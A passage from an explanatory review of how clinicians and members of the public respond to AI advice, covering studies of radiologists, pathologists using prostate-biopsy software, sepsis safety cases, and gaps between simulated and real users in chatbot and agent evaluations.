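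The accuracy of the advice mattered more. The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the network's estimate was within 20 points of the right answer, and rose by 16.8 points when the estimate was more than 80 points off, although only 371 readings involved estimates that far off. Estimates that were too high generally did more harm than estimates that were too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues caution that these results do not establish how advice affects a reader's thinking, because the network may make its worst errors on cases that are also hard for people.

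### Why noisy estimates exaggerate the differences

Most of the individual effects come from comparing 30 cases with 30 others. If a radiologist happened to get easier cases with the network's help, the network would seem more useful than it was. The variance of the measured effects is therefore the variance of the true effects plus the variance due to luck.

Suppose that a system reduces readers' errors by 0.5 points on average, that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each measurement has a standard error of 1. The system actually harms 16% of readers. But the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12, so the system appears to harm 33%.

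Yu and colleagues corrected for this with a method called *empirical Bayes*. They estimated how much of the variance came from luck and subtracted it, which left an estimate of the true variance, σ₀². They then moved each radiologist's measured effect towards the group average, μ₀:

corrected effect = (σ₀² × measured effect + s² × μ₀) / (σ₀² + s²),

where s is the standard error of that radiologist's measurement. The noisier the measurement, the further it moves. In the illustration, a reader with a measured loss of 1 point has a corrected gain of 0.2.

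The corrected effect is a better guess for each person than the uncorrected one, but the corrected effects vary less than the true ones. In the illustration, only about 1% of the corrected effects would be negative, although the system harms 16% of readers. If a safety case needs to state how many clinicians a system harms, that number should come from the estimated average and true variance, not from counting negative values among the corrected or uncorrected effects.

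Luck can also create a false link between skill and benefit. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unassisted cases appears unskilled, and then appears to improve with AI help even if the help made no difference. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, each extra point of unassisted error seemed to bring 0.36 points more benefit. When they used separate cases, they found no statistically significant link. Radiologists who were better without AI help generally remained better with it.

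### Whether less experienced clinicians gain more

Other studies have found larger benefits for less experienced readers. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists' correct diagnoses rose from 181 to 188 out of 240 with an AI assistant, with the largest increases among those with little experience. But the overall gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Every radiologist also did the assisted session second, sometimes on the same day, so practice may explain part of the gain.

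*Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* compared two radiologists assessing lung cancers. The one with the lower starting score improved significantly and the other did not, which the paper suggests may be a ceiling effect. The radiologist who improved was also the more experienced, with 26 years against 15, so the result does not support a simple rule about seniority. With only two readers, the pattern could also be the kind of false link that Yu and colleagues describe.

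Reviews that combine many studies do not settle the question either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior ones using it, after adjusting for the type of scan. This result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings because it compares how accurate the two groups were with AI, not how much AI helped them.

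The relationship between clinicians' seniority and how much they benefit from AI advice may also depend on the task and the system. If a hospital gives a tool only to its junior staff because it assumes they benefit most, it needs evidence for that assumption from the same tool and the same kind of work.

### What changed when pathologists had AI available

Yu and colleagues could not examine how readers change with practice, because the experiment mixed assisted and unassisted cases in random order. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) observed pathologists at three English hospitals over about two years. The system they studied, Paige Prostate, flags biopsy slides that may contain cancer and suggests a grade. The pathologists first worked without it. At two of the hospitals, they then had to record a diagnosis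 before seeing the system's output. In the final stage, pathologists at all three hospitals could look at the output whenever they liked.

In the middle stage, 21 of 386 reports changed after the pathologist saw the system's output, and five of the changes could have affected the patient's care. In one of these, the pathologist had noticed a tiny spot on a slide, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a special stain to check. The pathologist recorded the case as benign, knowing that the system would examine the slide next. The system flagged the spot, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer.

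Without the system, the pathologist would have ordered the stain. The study therefore counts the correction of the mistake as a benefit of AI, even though the pathologist might not have made the mistake if the AI had not been there. If the system had missed the spot, the pathologist might never have ordered the stain. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a clinician's "unassisted" diagnosis can change once they know that assistance is coming.

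Disagreement with the system also fell. At the first hospital, the final diagnosis differed from the system's in 23 of 250 cases (9%) in the middle stage and 9 of 336 (3%) in the final stage. At the second, disagreement fell from 10 of 136 cases (7%) to 6 of 157 (4%). One explanation is that pathologists follow the output more readily if they haven't already committed to a diagnosis. But the two stages involved different patients, and Browning and colleagues suggest that small numbers of benign cases explain much of the variation. They also suggest that pathologists may have looked more carefully in the middle stage because they knew the system would reveal anything they missed.

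The study cannot fully resolve this because it treats the final diagnosis as the right answer. If the system misses a cancer and the pathologist agrees, both appear to be correct. The proportions of benign and suspicious or malignant diagnoses did not change significantly between the first and final stages, which is reassuring. But a few additional missed cancers would not have shown up in those proportions.

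University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) quotes the study's lead author, Clare Verrill, as calling the results "vital evidence" that the health service can introduce such technology safely. In the paper itself, Browning and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that over-reliance could let cancers go undetected and ask pathologists to stay vigilant over time. Only 11 pathologists were eligible for the final survey. Even if those 11 were a random sample and all used the system safely, up to 24% of the wider population might not, at 95% confidence. Browning and colleagues describe their participants as a self-selected group with an interest in AI, and generally quite experienced.

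### A sepsis argument without the clinician's response

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) begins its safety argument for the AI Clinician, the sepsis system mentioned earlier, with four dangerous decisions. Expert clinicians defined these over several rounds, using their own judgement and the medical literature. One is giving no *vasopressor* (a drug that raises blood pressure) and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Another is giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

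In hospital records with 984,269 decision points, doctors made one of the four dangerous decisions 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have recommended such a decision 20,079 times. After Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty for these decisions, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

This compares the system's advice with the choices of doctors who never saw it. The 12% reduction would therefore apply to a clinician who followed every recommendation, but clinicians can choose which advice to follow. Suppose the system's advice was never dangerous where the doctor's own decision was. A clinician who rejected only the dangerous recommendations would then make no dangerous decisions, while one who accepted only the dangerous recommendations would make 40,418, nearly twice as many as the doctors in the records.

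Overriding the system may also be the right choice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions they labelled unsafe were probably deliberate. For example, doctors may want unusually high blood pressure in a patient with bleeding around the brain. The researchers leave the question of when clinicians act on or dismiss the advice to later work.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on this question that used 24 patient scenarios, chosen partly to vary how closely the AI Clinician's doses matched those that doctors had given. Responses may also depend on the type of decision. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps in treating sepsis, such as the first dose of fluids, but more open to it for complex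 decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, but if the pattern is common, clinicians are more receptive to AI advice when it is harder to check.

The omission extends beyond sepsis. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 safety projects and found only one, on ambulance calls, that used a method for understanding the wider working environment. They argue that the sepsis project could have considered that environment at several stages of AMLAS. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, interviewed two makers of medical AI and found that both judged safety mostly by the model's performance figures. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*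 argues that AMLAS and similar approaches do not fully address how clinicians use a system's output.

### What the prostate argument expects of pathologists

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) gives the clinician a much larger part. It covers Paige Prostate at one of the three hospitals. Clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers traced how a biopsy passes through the hospital and asked at each point what would happen if information were missing, unwanted, late or incorrect. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the system.

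The team identified eight hazards and rated the severity and probability of each, largely from their own experience with the system. These ratings and the measures to control the hazards depend on what pathologists do.

| What the pathologist has to do | Role in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the final decision instead of simply adopting the output | Control for seven of the eight hazards | Instructions and training, but a pathologist in an earlier study changed a correct diagnosis after seeing the output |
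| Keep searching the slide when the system highlights the wrong spot | Part of the reason for rating this hazard's severity as negligible | Experience at the hospital so far |
| Order a special stain in doubtful cases | Control for missed cancers and false alarms | Established practice, but orders fell once pathologists used the system |
| Read the slides unaided if the output is late | Reason for rating delays as negligible | The pathologists already did this before the system arrived |

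The special stain is a particular concern. Browning and colleagues found that the share of cases in which pathologists ordered it fell from 39% to 24% at the first hospital, from 26% to 14% at the second and from 40% to 21% at the third. They may be right that this is a reduction in unnecessary tests, but the total number of orders cannot show whether pathologists still order the stain when the system is wrong. The safety case needs evidence that they do, because it counts the stain as protection against the system's errors.

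The last assumption in the table could weaken with time. A pathologist who has spent years working without AI can easily do so again for an afternoon. One who trained with the system from the start may find this harder, which would make a delay more serious.

Jia and colleagues write that if the highlighted spot eventually led pathologists to search the rest of the tissue less carefully, the severity of that hazard would have to rise. This condition is useful, but somebody has to check whether pathologists are searching less carefully. All eight hazards concern output that is late, wrong or disputed, so the list has no separate entry for a pathologist who rejects a correct result or becomes less cautious because the system is there.

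### Training, display and selective advice

Training is the easiest remedy to recommend, and hospitals can require it of their staff, though nobody can require it of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, all the radiologists learned how accurate the network was, saw examples of its predictions, practised on trial cases and answered comprehension questions. They also received a bonus that rewarded effort. Their responses still varied widely, and badly wrong predictions still misled them. The preparation may have helped, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

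General warnings to be careful could increase errors. If the trusting reader in the first table learned to reject 80% of wrong advice but also began to reject 20% of right advice, their error rate would rise from 9.8% to 20%. Training has to improve clinicians' ability to tell right advice from wrong, which requires cases where they later learn the right answer.

Changing how the system presents its advice could help clinicians judge that advice. Yu and colleagues suggest adding explanations, such as where on the image the problem lies, but warn that extra information takes effort to use. Explanations can also be wrong. The pathologist in the earlier study had correctly identified a cancer, and the system agreed, but it highlighted a benign area as the most suspicious spot. The pathologist then changed the diagnosis to benign. Paige later added a map of all the suspicious tissue, which makes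 this mistake less likely, but the map can mark too much tissue, too little or the wrong part. These errors are three of the eight hazards in the safety case.

Another option is to withhold the output until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, as in the middle stage of Browning and colleagues' study. This preserves an independent opinion and gives the hospital a record of how each clinician responds to disagreement. It also takes time, and the third hospital abandoned this stage after 11 cases because of the extra data entry and the compulsory review of disagreements. A simpler version for routine use might need less of both. Withholding the output also did not stop one pathologist from relying on the system in advance.

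Hospitals could also offer advice only to clinicians who use it well. Yu and colleagues recommend first measuring each radiologist's response on realistic cases, since no characteristic reliably predicts it. The number of cases needed depends on how different the readers are. A hospital could test each reader on ten cases with wrong advice and approve anyone who rejects the advice in at least five. The discerning reader would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and the trusting reader would pass it about 3% of the time. The hospital would need about 90 such cases to distinguish a reader who rejects 80% of wrong advice from one who rejects 60% with similar reliability. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, each reader would have to read about 900 ordinary cases. The hospital could use a set with more wrong advice, but readers who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they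 would be at work. The hospital would also have to repeat the test as readers got used to the system.

The remaining option is to show advice only in some cases, such as when the system is confident. Suppose the system withholds its advice in the 15% of cases where it is least certain, and that these cases contain 60% of its errors. Suppose also that every reader working alone is wrong in 20% of these cases.

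| Reader (illustration) | Errors with advice in every case | Errors with advice withheld in uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Trusting | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 20% |

Withholding the advice protects the trusting reader from many of the system's errors but deprives the discerning reader of advice they could have used well. If most of a hospital's readers were discerning, the change would increase total errors. The calculation also assumes that readers treat the remaining advice as they did before. They might instead trust it more, because they know the system now gives advice only when its confidence is high.

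## Members of the public who consult a language model

Unlike a clinician using diagnostic software, someone who types their symptoms into a chatbot at home usually isn't trained to question its output, and they also write the input themselves. The chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and generates a reply to whatever the user writes. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health-related conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about personal symptoms or conditions.

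In an open conversation, users choose what to mention, how to phrase it, when to stop and what to believe, and people differ in all four. If a case consists of ten facts and a patient may mention or omit each one, there are 1,023 possible first messages, not counting differences in wording. Most tests use a single message that contains all ten facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such tidy cases and what patients first say the *preformulation gap*.

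### What happened when 1,298 people asked for help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about an illness. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, and aimed for groups that resembled the national population. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

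The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group talked to GPT-4o, one to Llama 3, and one to Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

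| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Chooses the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a model chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

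The scoring may partly explain why participants using the models did worse than the models alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But both the participants and the models had to choose a single course of action, and participants using GPT-4o still did much worse at this than GPT-4o alone.

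Performance fell at two stages. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

The first loss came partly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message contained only some of the necessary facts. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

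The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking suggestions at random.

Participants also used the model in very different ways. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. One trusted the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a fact and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

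In an extreme case, two people with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage sent GPT-4o similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency in the model, but what the users chose to say may also have mattered. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how the headache began.

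The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

The participants were acting, so they had the symptoms in writing and felt no pain or fear. Real patients know more about how they feel, but they may panic and may find their symptoms harder to describe. The results are therefore better evidence of how conversations can fail than of how often they fail in real emergencies.

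### Newer models, but no newer test with people

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment yet in which people use models from 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. A model that asks good questions could reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

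Tests of newer models often use written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 such cases to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) used written cases to test a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and reported that the feature underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

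Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of that figure came from the test itself. The original test made the model answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The 51.6% came from 64 responses to only four cases, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of all 60 original cases to six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format. Three of the combinations were these:

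| Patient's message | Model's answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Urgency too low, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original structured wording | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

When the model answered in free text instead of with one letter, its error rate in the emergencies rose from 21% to 50%, although the patient's message was identical. Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended care on the same day, which the scoring classed as care within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to the emergency department at once. So the 50% partly reflects the difficulty of turning prose into one of four letters.

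Real users also have to interpret the prose. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. The safety of such an answer depends on whether the reader does the check and understands the result. In one example from *CARE-Bench*, a reply to a dizzy user puts the one necessary step, answering a question from the model, at the very end. Two people could read that reply and do different things, and a test without people cannot measure how often this happens.

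### The same symptoms in different words

Ordinary records make it hard to separate the effect of wording from that of medical facts, because people who write anxiously or make many typing errors may also differ in age or illness. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing only the style of a message and giving both versions to the same model.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, did this with GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases that only one sex can have, such as ovarian cancer. They made nine changes, which altered the patient's gender, the tone or the typing. Some were meant to imitate particular kinds of patients, such as people with health anxiety or limited English. They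 then used another language model to classify whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource.

A language model can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also collected repeat answers to the unchanged messages and subtracted the rate at which those answers differed. If the advice changed in 10% of cases on a repeat and in 17% after a change of style, the effect of the style would be 7 percentage points. The table shows the effects on whether the model advised patients to manage at home.

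| Change to the message | Advice changed (points above repeats) | Wrong switch to managing at home (points above repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful, dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

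Dramatic language had the largest effect on both measures. Advice about seeing a clinician changed less, by 2.8 points on average, and advice about tests and other resources by 3.2 points. Overall accuracy did not change, but the more dangerous kind of error became more common.

After most of the changes to the messages, the models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than men. With extra spaces in the message, errors were about 7 percentage points more common for women. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay there. The researchers found similar gaps when they removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed, so removing a name or pronoun may not remove the difference in treatment.

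Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in conversations, using 1,333 written cases in which a language model played the patient. Changes to the patient's gender or typing reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in conversations of several turns. Accuracy fell by almost as much, 7.5 points, when the diagnosing model was given the whole case at once, although they write that conversation amplifies the problem.

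The method isolates the effect of wording only if the rewriting keeps the facts the same, which is difficult. The researchers used a small language model to make four of the nine changes and checked its output by hand. For Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, a physician checked the 60 rewrites and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content, so the team replaced them. Style can also carry medical information, since "I may have had some chest pain" is weaker evidence than "I had chest pain". A patient's sex can too, because some diseases that affect both sexes are more common in one.

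A program that inserts typing errors also only crudely imitates somebody writing in a second language, who might use the wrong word for a symptom or leave it out. The experiment is good evidence that those models responded to irrelevant features, but weak evidence of how they would treat any particular group of patients. Newer models may be less sensitive. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, patient-style wording slightly improved the results when the models answered with a letter, though the rewrites all used one general style.

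### How a language model plays the user

Testing with every kind of user would take a lot of recruiting, so many developers have a second language model play the user. The simplest method is to give a general-purpose model a written role. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge and gave it one of their scenarios. They also told it not to invent symptoms and to write short messages in everyday language. A program passed messages between the simulated patient and the model under test until the patient answered the same two questions as the human participants.

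Developers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on selected examples. If the examples are recorded conversations, the model can learn to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. It may then pick up habits that a written role leaves out, such as giving one-word answers, but only the habits of people in the recordings.

Bean and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the course of action. Repeated runs of the same simulator with the same instructions capture little of the variation in a sample of ten people.

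The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o scored only about 3 points higher on choosing the right course of action. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A developer who used the simulations to decide which illnesses needed more work would often have chosen the wrong ones.

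### Too polite and too helpful

A much larger comparison comes from customer service. In the τ-bench tasks, a user asks an automated agent for help with things like changing a flight or returning a purchase, and a language model normally plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with 451 people across 165 tasks, keeping the agent and tasks the same, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

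The simulators were more cooperative than people and more uniform in style. They gave complete information early and seldom showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. Simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did. For example, GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

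Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into a score from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour and compare how often people and the simulator do something, such as use polite words. If the two rates are H and M, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

If people were polite in 20% of their messages and a simulator was polite in 40%, the simulator would score 67. The other two measures compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of it.

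Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The four models fine-tuned to act as users or to seem more human scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators.

The behaviour measures compare rates for whole groups, so a simulator could get a high score by acting like the average person every time, without covering the range of human behaviour. Simulated partners in the kitchen and spacecraft games had a similar weakness.

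### Which people the simulations misrepresent

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared groups of users. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to do retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent based on GPT-4o. The Americans were white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

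The researchers chose 18 tasks according to how often the agent had succeeded in five trials with simulated users. They included three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20%, for an average of 50%. The last column of the table shows how far the success rate with real people differed from the rate with simulated users, averaged over the levels of difficulty.

| Users | Agent's success with them | Average gap from simulated users |
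|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the agent's overall success rate was almost exactly the 50% found in the simulation, but only because the simulation's errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At a typical level of difficulty, the simulation was wrong by nearly 12 percentage points. For AAVE speakers, it overestimated the agent's overall success rate by more than 10 points. The difference between the two dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks.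 Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Some of the gap probably comes from luck in the five trials. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five. The agent would therefore do somewhat better on tasks in the 0% class in a second test, even with the same simulated users. This may partly explain why real Americans succeeded in 31% of those tasks. It does not explain why they succeeded in only 39% of the tasks in the 60% class, or why AAVE speakers did worse than others on the same tasks.

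An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer could raise a published score by almost 9 points just by changing the simulator.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with real people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 49% and the user alone in 40%. With real people, these figures were 24% and 62%. Real people more often misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. A developer who relied on the simulations might focus on correcting the agent's execution when the agent had a greater need to get better at noticing and clearing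 up misunderstandings.

Changing a simulator's instructions can make it more realistic. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, the gap narrowed for some of the groups it had represented worst. Telling it to write as a member of a particular group is riskier. Seshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such instructions often failed to bring a model's answers closer to the group's, or relied on harmful stereotypes.

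### Where simulated users are still useful

A failure with a simulated user is worth investigating because it shows that the system can fail in that conversation. A hundred successes are much weaker evidence that the system works, since the simulator may never do what a confused or impatient person would. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) recommends simulations for early design decisions, but not as a replacement for studies with people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) gives reason to doubt even early use. It compared real and simulated participants in tests of where people click on a screen, and found that the simulations could miss mistakes that large groups of people made. The simulations predicted the designer's intentions better than users' behaviour.

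Some medical developers still rely on simulated patients for the conversation itself. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a tool that questions patients and recommends how urgently they need care. GPT-5.2 ran one version of the tool, played the patient and judged the results. Human evaluators also rated the tool's work on 40 cases. They can identify bad advice, but they cannot tell whether a real patient would have given the tool the same information or followed its recommendation.

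Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators use tests with human users as a basis for evaluating such systems before deployment. Payments to participants can be small. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting staff time and other costs. Recruiting suitable participants can be harder. Seshadri and colleagues wanted about 40 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, the group with whom the agent did worst, but could recruit only 22.
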